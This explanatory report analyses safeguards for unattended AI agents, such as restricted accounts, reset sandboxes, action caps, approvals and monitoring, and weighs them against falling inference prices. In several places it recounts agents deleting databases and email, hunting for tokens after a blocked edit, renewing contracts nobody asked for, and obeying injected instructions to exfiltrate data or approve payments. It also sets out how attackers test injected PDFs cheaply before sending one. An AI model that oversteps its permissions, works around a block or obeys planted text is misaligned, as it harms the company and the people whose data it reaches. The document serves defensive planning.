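In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a few weeks before its premiere on 22 November. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly given the agent access to its server. Gil (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

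According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the broadcaster TV4 found that human error caused the deletion of the season's edit, that a backup had failed, and that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but it won't air until 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* opens by treating the agent's role as fact and only later mentions that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor".

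The table leaves this case out because TV4's finding deserves more weight than anonymous sources. An account that couldn't delete finished episodes would have protected them from a person just as well as from an agent, and so would a tested backup. In the real agent incidents, how much data was permanently lost also depended heavily on copies and undo periods that had nothing to do with the agent.

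### Why the step ceiling does so badly

The table makes step ceilings look almost useless, partly because a database that disappears in nine seconds is more likely to become news than an agent that clicks "Save" all night. Yet agents that kept running without progress were the most common complaint in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied.

None of the five incidents was an endless loop, the failure a step ceiling is designed to stop. If the invoice agent got stuck at 8 p.m. on a Friday and repeated one click every ten seconds until 8 a.m. on Monday, it would click 21,600 times. At 15 cents per click, roughly what Claude Opus 4.8 cost per tool call in *OSWorld 2.0*, the company would owe about $3,240. A ceiling of 700 actions would stop the agent within two hours, at a cost of $105. Few companies would publicize a $3,240 loss, so it would be a mistake to drop the ceiling because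 loops rarely appear in incident reports.

Quiet errors are missing from the reported incidents for the same reason. An agent that enters a wrong amount in one of every 200 invoices could cost a company more over a year than a deleted database that its host recovers in three days, but such errors are less dramatic to report, and perhaps nobody has noticed them. None of the three safeguards would catch them, so a fuller set of incidents might make all three look less effective.

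Successful refusals don't make the news either. When an accounting program rejects an agent's attempt to change a bank account number, the result is an error in a log that the company may never read. Published incidents therefore come mostly from people whose access controls were too loose, so they can't show how often tight controls work or how often agents get around them. They also can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many runs went well. The controlled tests of overreach are a better guide to how often that happens, despite their own problems.

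### How much weight the accounts can bear

Most of these incidents involved coding agents that used commands or an API, and none of the reports describes an agent clicking through a screen. The lesson about permissions should still apply to agents that click, since the server checks permissions the same way. The lesson about speed applies less, because a computer-use agent would take much longer to delete hundreds of records one by one. But "Select all" followed by "Delete" takes only two clicks, and in a program without an undo period, that could do as much harm as the PocketOS request.

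Several of the accounts also rely on one person each. The account of the website incident comes from a single developer's post, and nearly everything known about Yue's inbox comes from Yue. Other sources have a stake in who gets blamed. Crane was facing angry customers and had contacted lawyers when he blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway wants to keep its customers. Amazon sells Kiro, so blaming a misconfigured role suits Amazon better than blaming the tool.

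Despite these interests, all three accounts mention excessive access. Railway's is the most persuasive because Abdelwahab admits that Railway's own setup process led a customer to a token with too many permissions. Amazon's is less persuasive because blaming excessive access suits a company selling an AI tool, but the Financial Times's sources, who had no such motive, also described agents with an engineer's full permissions.

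The agents' apologies are the weakest evidence. When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane treats as a confession. But a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation from the text available to it, and that explanation may not match what caused the action. The rule that the agent quoted most fully was a ban on destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, but the deletion didn't use git. The agent may well have ignored the rule's purpose, but its apology doesn't show that it had considered the rule and disregarded it.

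OpenClaw apologized to Yue too, and said the deletions wouldn't happen again because it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show her a plan and get approval before acting. Saving the rule might help it survive the next compaction, if the agent reloads its memory file, but as long as the agent can delete email, Yue would be relying on the same kind of safeguard that had just failed.

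## How do the three safeguards work together, and what harm do they still allow?

Suppose the invoice agent now has all three safeguards. Its account can read supplier records and create drafts. Its virtual machine is new each night and can reach only the accounting program and the folder of PDFs. The harness stops the run after 700 actions. These limits stop some failures and reduce the damage from others, but the agent can still enter a wrong amount without breaking any of them.

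### Four bad nights

Suppose an invoice shows $1,000 before tax and $1,200 after tax, and the agent enters $1,000 in its draft. None of the safeguards prevents this error. The account has to let the agent create drafts, and a wrong draft takes the same dozen actions as a correct one, so the agent stays under the step ceiling. The disposable sandbox doesn't help either. The account does stop the agent from approving or paying the draft, but the company will still underpay the supplier by $200 unless somebody checks the draft against the PDF invoice.

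On Tuesday the agent notices that a supplier's address has changed and tries to correct the record, but the accounting program blocks the edit. The agent may then look for another way, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token. A fresh machine should hold no forgotten password file or manager's session for it to find, and the step cap ends the search if it runs too long. The company is left with an old address and perhaps an invoice that nobody has entered. An agent that can't add a new supplier could also cause a more awkward problem by entering the invoice under an existing supplier with a similar name, because its account permits every step of that.

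On Wednesday a PDF contains a malicious instruction. The safeguard that acts first depends on what the attacker wants:

- If the text tells the agent to change a bank account number, the accounting program refuses.
- If it tells the agent to download and run a program, the network rules block the download. The wipe removes any malware that arrived inside the PDF itself.
- If it tells the agent to create hundreds of false invoices, the cap stops it after about 58 drafts at the usual dozen actions each, or after 116 if keyboard shortcuts cut that to six. A daily limit in the accounting program would stop it at 60 in either case.

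An attacker who understands this setup would ask for something the agent is allowed to do, such as drafting one plausible invoice for work that never happened. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) describes an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because the invoice's description includes the words "CFO pre-approved". The restricted agent can't approve anything, but it can copy those words into the draft, where a busy manager may believe them.

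On Thursday the agent gets stuck and clicks "Save" over and over until the harness ends the run at 700 actions. If each click saves another copy, the account's rights limit the copies to drafts. Wiping the machine helps if the browser froze, but if the fault is in the accounting program, the same thing will probably happen on Friday. The company has to pay for the wasted actions, delete any duplicates and enter the invoices the agent never reached.

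### Why each safeguard needs the others

A disposable machine protects very little if the agent logs in as an administrator. The agent could delete every supplier in a few clicks, and resetting the machine would not restore the supplier list, because the list is stored elsewhere.

A restricted account offers less protection on a shared machine. If the finance manager is logged in to the accounting program in another browser window, the agent can act with her permissions by clicking in that window by mistake. Anyone else using the machine could also act through the agent's session, and the log would record those actions under the agent's name.

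The cap also depends on the account's restrictions, since a limit of 700 actions offers little protection if a single action can pay out $50,000. But without a cap, even the restricted account could keep adding drafts to the ledger all night.

The three safeguards depend on the agent being unable to reach the software that enforces them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four popular agents of the OpenClaw type. It compares the model to an untrusted user, and the software around it to the operating system's kernel, which decides what users may do. In all four agents, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-processing code might be able to switch off the file controls. A step counter that ran with those privileges would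 be just as exposed.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. If the cap ends a run at 1 a.m. but the login stays valid until 8 a.m., anyone who has copied the session token can use it for seven more hours. Wiping the machine doesn't help, because the copy is somewhere else. The harness should log the agent out of the accounting program however a run ends. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents destroys the session's tokens and finalizes the audit logs in the same step as the reset.

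### Harm that breaks no rule

OpenAI distinguishes everything an agent can reach from its effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible with the controls in place. It also suggests identifying the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another person or system has to make a decision. For the invoice agent, that is a night of false drafts and the disclosure of whatever it has read.

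Permissions limit which operations an agent can perform, but a permitted operation may still not serve the task. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The company may well permit payments to that vendor, and the amount may be within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. An account that can only create drafts would block this payment, but it would not block a draft with the wrong tax code or a draft for an invoice that the company is disputing.

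Several permitted steps can also combine to cause harm. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker tricks the agent into treating current records as old. The agent, which has permission for both steps, deletes the records and emails out a summary containing their data.

A data leak is harder to repair than a bad entry, because stolen bank details can't be taken back from an attacker. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the risk of theft rises sharply when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and one proposed rule is never to let an agent have all three.

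The invoice agent needs supplier records and has to read PDFs from strangers, so the company can only remove its ability to send data out. Network rules remove most of that ability, but accounting programs often have communication features of their own. If the program can email a supplier a question about an invoice, or shows suppliers the comments on a draft, the agent can send data out without contacting any forbidden address. The administrator should turn those features off for the agent's account.

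Limiting how many records the agent can read would also help. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* describes an assistant for client advisers and recommends capping its database queries per session, to prevent bulk extraction of records even if an administrator has set its permissions wrongly. An action cap is a poor substitute, because if the accounting program lists 50 suppliers per page, an agent could page through 5,000 suppliers in about 100 clicks. A cap of 60 supplier records a night would be much tighter, provided that the list page shows only names.

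Some disclosure to the model's provider is part of the design. OpenAI notes that the harness may send prompts and tool results to the provider even when a company runs the harness on its own machines. A computer-use agent's tool results include screenshots, so the provider receives whatever is on the screen. The virtual machine's network rules don't prevent this if the harness runs outside the machine, as it should. The company has to address the disclosure in its contract with the provider or hide the fields it doesn't want to share.

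Small errors can add up because the cap and the daily limit reset with each run. At 40 invoices a night and 250 nights a year, the agent enters 10,000 invoices. If it gets one in 200 wrong, that is 50 wrong entries a year. A clerk who checked five random drafts each night would take 40 nights on average to find the first error, and by then the agent would have made about eight.

A consistent error is easier to find but can cost more. If one supplier bills every day and its invoice layout leads the agent to overstate the total by $30, the company would overpay $7,500 in a year if nobody noticed. The clerk's random sample would include that supplier about once every eight nights, so a careful check might limit the loss to $240. Starting each run on a fresh machine doesn't prevent this error and can even help it persist. If the clerk corrects Tuesday's draft, Wednesday's run will repeat the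 mistake unless somebody also changes the agent's instructions.

### Checks that work outside the run

Companies had most of the remedies for such errors long before they had AI agents, because clerks also misread invoices and sometimes steal.

The most valuable additional safeguard is a person's approval before any step that nobody can reverse, which in the invoice job is the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The accounting program can enforce this by refusing to pay any invoice that an authorized person hasn't approved.

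Approval works only if the approver looks at the evidence. Auth0, which sells login software, relays a scenario from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. A finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. The manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment without checking. The approval screen should therefore show the original PDF beside the draft, with the bank details from the supplier's record, and leave out the agent's explanation of why the invoice is fine. People also stop reading requests when they get too many, so one review before the payment run is better than a question about every draft.

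When drafting and approving are separate, neither the agent nor the approver can complete a payment alone. The six agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes. A second agent might catch a random slip, but two copies of the same model may well misread the same layout or obey the same hidden instruction. A script that compares numbers is less flexible but doesn't share those weaknesses.

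Reconciliation is that kind of comparison. A script can check each draft against the purchase order and the record of what the company received, and a clerk can compare the ledger with the supplier's statement at the end of the month. The statement would reveal Monday's error because it would list $1,200 where the ledger has $1,000. Neither check catches everything. Many small purchases have no purchase order, and a fraudster who has seen a genuine order can send a false invoice that matches it.

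The company also needs backups that can't be deleted with the agent's account or any other credential the agent can reach. PocketOS lost its newest backups along with its database. Backups should go back further than the company usually takes to notice a problem. They mainly protect against mass deletion, which the restricted account should already prevent unless somebody assigns it the wrong role. They're a clumsy way to fix a few bad drafts, because restoring last week's ledger would also erase a week of good entries.

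Logs need the same protection. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

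A log that nobody can edit may still mislead reviewers. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent made them. OpenAI recommends recording each action along with who started the task, what the task was and what changed. A reviewer can then ask why a run meant to enter invoices opened a contract.

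### What official guidance asks for

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised third-party components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say early adopters have already experienced all ten, but they name a specific incident for only six. Privilege abuse is one of the other four, and a later incident at PocketOS is a good example of it.

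Restricted accounts, disposable machines and step limits address several of these risks, but they do little against misplaced trust, where a person authorized to approve a payment approves a bad one.

The six agencies' guidance and Sotiropoulos's summary of OWASP's mitigations agree on the main points and leave similar gaps.

| Subject | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Sotiropoulos, for OWASP | What they leave open |
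|---|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Minimum rights for the task, a separate identity for each agent, and a fresh check of each request | Strict scopes for tools, and tokens tied to one workflow | What to do when a program offers only broad roles |
| Isolation | Segmentation, with high-risk agents in separate domains | Sandboxing, and separation between agents | Which type of sandbox to use, and whether to wipe it after every run |
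| Limits | Rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks | Throttles and rate limits | What to count, and how high to set the limit |

Because this advice gives no numbers, a company could follow it with a cap of 50,000 actions and a virtual machine that it never resets. The omission is understandable, since a sensible cap for entering invoices would not suit repairing servers.

The agencies also say that organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but they don't define either term. Drafting invoices seems low-risk if the agent can't pay them, but it may be sensitive because supplier records often contain bank details. A cautious reader could conclude that the agencies rule out the invoice agent, though others could read them as describing how to build it. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. If most suppliers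 can send invoices as structured data, an ordinary import might replace much of the agent's work.

OWASP's broader principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Unlike least privilege, it covers how long an agent may act before somebody checks its work. It is also harder to apply, because an administrator can look up an account's rights on a settings page but has no such setting for an agent's autonomy. Sotiropoulos's list also includes approval of each action, which an unattended run by definition can't have. The nearest equivalent is approval of each consequence, such as a payment.

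### Do tight limits remove the point of having an agent?

Critics object that an agent is valuable because it can deal with things nobody planned for, and every limit takes some of that away. The invoice agent that can't add a supplier has to leave that job to a clerk, even though it could have done it in a minute. The Frontier Model Forum recommends restricting what agents can do in its brief, but concedes that this may make them less usable. It sees a particular problem with granting rights for one task and revoking them straight afterwards, because agents are appealing largely for recurring jobs that nobody wants to authorize every day. Pirch and colleagues likewise find that the agents built for security give up some usability or flexibility for isolation.

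Strict limits can also make a company less safe if employees avoid them. OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work may push people towards tools with less oversight. For example, a clerk tired of the restricted agent could install another one on her own computer and log it in with her own account.

Anthropic replies that a tight boundary lets people supervise less. It offers programmers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without asking permission for each action. It also argues that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. On this view, the limits make the agent more useful overall, because a company would not risk leaving an unrestricted one unattended.

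A rough calculation supports this for the invoice job. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to enter an invoice, or two hours for 40. If the agent takes 80 minutes and the clerk has to watch it throughout, the company saves 40 minutes. If the clerk can leave it alone and spend one minute checking each draft in the morning, the company saves 80. New suppliers take ten minutes each morning, so the restricted agent saves 70 minutes, which is still more than the supervised one. An ordinary scheduler also solves the recurring-job problem here, since it can enable the account at 11 p.m. and disable it when the run ends.

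The critics' case against limits is stronger for general assistants, because users may ask them for almost anything and narrow permissions will block many reasonable requests. The six agencies would accept that loss, since they advise putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until the technology matures. A company that disagrees can keep the assistant's broad access and have someone supervise it, but then the assistant is no longer running unattended.

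Anthropic's reply is also limited, because a boundary justifies less supervision only of the harms it blocks. The clerk no longer has to watch for changed bank details, but still has to check the amounts, because the agent can enter a wrong one without crossing any boundary.

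## Why do these limits matter more as inference gets cheaper?

The price of inference, the work a trained model does each time it replies, used to be an accidental limit on unattended agents. A company that pays $20 a night to have an agent process invoices hesitates to add more runs, and somebody notices when a stuck agent doubles the bill. As the price falls, companies can start more runs and are less likely to notice the bad ones, while the most harm a single run can do stays the same. Cheaper inference also makes monitoring more affordable, and newer models may cause less harm per run, so total harm won't necessarily rise.

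### What has happened to prices

Several different prices matter here, and in 2026 they didn't all fall.

The average price that customers pay per token has roughly halved. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Silicon Data's price index fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. A second index, based on what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic models, fell 48% from its peak in February. Price cuts explain part of the drop. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026). The average has also fallen because customers have switched to cheaper models and because agents' long sessions repeat a lot of text, which providers store and charge less for.

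The price of a given level of ability has fallen more slowly on one measure. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The uncertainty is large, with a range of roughly 10% to 59%. All of the decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices. The average list price rose slightly, and the quality-adjusted price didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. (The Luna cut came on 30 July, probably too late to count.)

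Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a much faster rate, with the cost of reaching a given capability falling very roughly five- to tenfold each year. Epoch AI measures the lowest cost at which any model can reach a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. A company that switches whenever a cheaper model is good enough should see a rate closer to Epoch AI's, but one that keeps the same model may see no change until its provider cuts the price.

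The cost of finishing a task also depends on how many tokens the agent uses, which neither figure includes. Gartner (2026) estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. Epoch AI describes a case in which token use fell while the price per token rose. To reach about 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

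The cost of running computer-use agents has also both risen and fallen. On *OSWorld 2.0*'s long tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $34 per task and its successor, Opus 4.8, about $72. By September, costs were much lower. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on 52 of those tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned 75.0% of the available credit for $7.39 per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 59.9% for $2.91. Opus 4.8 had earned 54.8% in the earlier test. The tasks and settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but different settings alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

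Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price per completed task. This doesn't contradict the computer-use figures, because Zhu studied text and code and had to apply token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, raises the possibility that agents are getting more expensive as they take on longer tasks. If so, cost could keep limiting the most ambitious uses for some time. It would limit the invoice agent less, because that agent does the same job every year and can use the cheapest model that does it well. Cost is therefore likely to stop mattering first for the routine work that companies hand to unattended agents.

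### Cost as an accidental brake

The argument for stricter limits has four steps:

1. While runs are expensive, a company starts only those that seem worth the money, and somebody asks questions when one costs too much.
2. When the price falls, the company starts more runs, and a stuck run can continue for longer before anyone cares about the bill.
3. Each run still logs in with the same rights, so the most damage it can do hasn't changed.
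4. Unless the chance of harm per run falls as fast as the number of runs rises, the company should expect more harmful runs in total.

Some evidence supports the first two steps. Aggarwal and colleagues cut their benchmarks down to small representative sets partly because of cost, noting that running a single model on one long benchmark had cost about $4,000. Phillips reports that businesses' token use kept rising in August and September while their spending stayed flat. A company with a fixed budget can buy twice as many tokens if the price halves.

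Some of the growth in token use comes from longer runs, so more tokens don't necessarily mean more runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month. Neither figure counts unattended runs or agents that use a screen.

Cost may also become a brake again. In November, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the price of renting AI chips had risen while token prices fell, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so providers may not be able to keep token prices this low. But a company shouldn't rely on a safeguard that comes and goes with a price war.

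### A small risk repeated many times

Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. If the runs are independent, meaning that harm in one doesn't make harm in another more or less likely, the chance of at least one harmful run in n is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| Runs | Chance of at least one harmful run | Average number of harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
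| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The 0.1% chance of harm per run is an assumption, because nobody has measured it. One agent that runs 250 nights a year would take four years to reach 1,000 runs, while a company with 40 such agents would reach 1,000 in 25 nights. To keep the chance of at least one harmful run in 10,000 at 9.5%, the company would have to reduce the chance of harm per run a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

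Real runs aren't independent. They share a model, a set of instructions and an accounting program, so a fault in any of these can affect every run. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 short tasks. It fully completed 42 of them every time and six of them never. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 88.0% of the tasks, barely above the average success rate of 87.2%. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been close to 100%. Harmful runs probably cluster in the same way. When Anthropic retried the phishing prompt that made Claude send out login keys, it worked 24 times out of 25.

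If harmful runs cluster, the company should expect trouble less often but on a larger scale. Suppose it has 100 agents running each night, and on one night in 1,000 a faulty update makes all of them do harm. Each run still has a 0.1% chance of harm, but the chance of any harm over ten nights, or 1,000 runs, is only about 1%, compared with 63% if runs fail independently. The average number of harmful runs is the same in both cases, but with clustering, a bad night produces 100 of them.

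A company will therefore have bad nights less often than the figures for independent runs indicate, but those nights could be worse. After any change, a company with many agents should start a few and check what they did before starting the rest. It also needs a limit on total drafts across all its agents, because 100 accounts limited to 60 drafts each could still create 6,000 in a night.

The formula also assumes that the company changes nothing after the first harmful run. Normally, it would look for the cause and fix it, which is easier when many runs share one cause. But it has to notice the harm first, and thousands more runs may have finished by then.

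### A money cap loosens by itself

At 2 cents per action, a $5 spending cap stops the agent after 250 actions. If the price falls to 0.2 cents, the same cap allows 2,500.

The differences between current models are even larger. This table uses Aggarwal and colleagues' averages for short desktop tasks, with the last two columns calculated from them.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost per action | Actions for $5 |
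|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 71 cents | 3.6 cents | about 140 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 11 cents | 0.54 cents | about 930 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 1.1 cents | 0.03 cents | about 17,000 |

A company that switched from Astra to Luna and kept its $5 cap would allow over a hundred times as many actions per run. At Luna's rate, the stuck agent that clicked "Save" all weekend would cost about $6, too little to stand out on a bill.

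If prices rise, a money cap can also become too tight and end a run that is working properly halfway through the night's invoices. Even at constant prices, the cost of the same work can vary. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that with programming agents, the most expensive run on a problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and that using more tokens didn't lead to more success.

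A cap of 700 actions per run stays the same when inference prices fall or the model changes, but it doesn't limit the number of runs. If cheaper inference leads the company to run 20 copies of the invoice agent, one for each subsidiary, together they can take 14,000 actions a night. The company should therefore also limit how many runs its scheduler can start in a day.

### Why people can't review every run

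A person's time doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. If a clerk who costs the company $30 an hour spends one minute checking each draft invoice, each check costs 50 cents. At 12 actions per invoice and the rates in the table, the agent's work costs about 43 cents with Astra, 6 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash and a third of a cent with Luna. The check goes from about half of the combined cost with Astra to almost all of it with Luna, and a manager looking for savings will be tempted to drop it.

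People can also review only so much work. A clerk needs 40 minutes to check the 40 invoices one agent handles each night, and would need most of a working day to check the work of ten agents. Microsoft's guidance similarly notes that attended runs can't grow in number without more people.

Asking a person to approve each action works even less well. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its prompts and paid less attention as the prompts increased. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they interrupted the agent more often when it went off track, which nobody can do during an unattended run.

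Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, a large but one-time reduction. If the number of runs then grows a little more than sixfold, people receive as many prompts as before.

### Attackers can retry more cheaply too

Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time given 100 adaptive attempts. The single-attempt rate therefore greatly understates a company's exposure to a persistent attacker.

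If the 100 attempts had been independent, a 0.1% success rate per attempt would have given a 9.5% chance of at least one success. The measured result is lower, perhaps because some defences resisted every variation. But the 0.1% is rounded, and a true rate of 0.055% would also explain the lower result.

An attacker who sent the company 100 strange invoices would probably attract attention, so it would be safer to rent the same model, set up a similar accounting program and test the PDFs there. At the rates in the table, running an agent through 100 test invoices would cost about $43 with Astra and $6.50 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker could then send only the version that worked best. It might still fail, because the attacker doesn't know the company's exact instructions or settings, but each failed attempt costs very little.

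Newer models resist these attacks better, and if resistance improves faster than prices fall, attackers will be worse off. The accounting program blocks the agent from editing bank details whether or not that happens.

### Could cheap inference make agents safer?

The most convincing objection is that the company can spend the savings on monitoring. Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can inspect incoming content even if a larger one does the work. Suppose a monitor reads 3,000 tokens before each action, enough for the instructions and a screenshot. Checking all 480 actions in a normal invoice run, which would have been extravagant a few years ago, would cost about 29 cents at Luna's input price, plus a little for the replies.

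Anthropic's automated approval system for Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. If a monitor caught the same share of serious harm, a 0.1% risk per run would fall to 0.017%. The chance of at least one harmful run in 1,000 would drop from 63% to about 16%, but over 10,000 runs it would be 82%. Such a monitor would offset roughly a sixfold increase in runs. It might do worse with an agent that uses a screen, because it is hard to tell from a click what it will do, and it would sometimes block legitimate work.

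Better models could also reduce the harm per run. Anthropic reports that failures have become less likely as its models and safeguards have improved. But it has also given the models far more access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around a restriction. A company that gives a safer model more access may end up with the same total risk.

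Lower prices don't always come with better models. Luna costs very little but scored 30 percentage points below the best agents on short tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched the best score on those tasks but earned only 35.3% of the credit on the long ones, about half as much as Astra at the same setting. A company that chose its model after a trial on short tasks could save money on every run but end up with an agent that makes more mistakes.

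Cheaper inference needn't increase total harm, because monitoring and better models can lower the risk of each run. If a company doubles its runs and halves the risk of each, the expected harm stays the same. But these measures only change how likely harm is, while restricted rights and an action cap limit the damage when the monitoring or the model fails. A company that can afford a monitor should use it alongside the fixed limits.

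### When the machine costs more than the model

Cheap inference may directly weaken one safeguard, the disposable sandbox, because a fresh machine can become the largest part of the bill. Microsoft charges $0.40 an hour in the United States, and up to $0.80 in other regions, for a cloud PC in Windows 365 for Agents. It rounds usage up to the next full hour, so a two-minute desktop task that costs 11 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash could need 40 cents of machine time.

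The machine for the invoice agent's 80-minute run would be billed for two hours, or 80 cents. The run's 480 actions would cost about $17 with Astra, $2.60 with Gemini 3.8 Flash or 14 cents with Luna. Saving on the machine would hardly be worth the trouble with Astra. But the machine accounts for 85% of the cost with Luna, so an operator might leave one running for several jobs without resetting it.

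Operators may be able to avoid most of this cost without giving up the reset. Microsoft totals the time tasks use in each hour before rounding, so thirty two-minute tasks in the same hour should cost about 40 cents, not $12. Scheduling short jobs together, each on a freshly reset machine, would save nearly as much as sharing one machine. And 80 cents a night is $200 a year, much less than the cost of cleaning up after a single serious infection.

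### What data would settle the question

Total harm depends on the number of runs, the chance that a run does harm, and the damage each harmful run causes. Published figures on prices and token use are only indirect evidence of the number of runs. Incident reports leave out the runs that went well, so they don't show the risk per run.

A single company has too few runs to measure a small risk of serious harm. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 does serious harm, it would need about 3,000 independent runs without any, which would take about eight years at one run a night. Companies that host agents for many customers could collect this much data quickly. They would have to publish the number of unattended runs and the number confirmed harmful, using the same definition of harm each year, and break both down by model, access rights and type of monitoring. They would also have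 to check a random sample of runs that seemed fine, because reported harm could also fall if people stopped looking for it.

OpenAI's July price cuts offer a way to test whether cost was limiting use. According to CodeReport Global, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and that of another model, Terra, by only 20% at the same time. If cost was limiting use, existing Luna customers should have increased their runs more than Terra customers did, and let stuck runs go on for longer. Comparing harmful runs in the two groups would show whether the risk per run stayed the same as use grew. The comparison should also cover how often customers reset their machines and how many drafts or other results a person still checked, because cheaper inference could have changed both.
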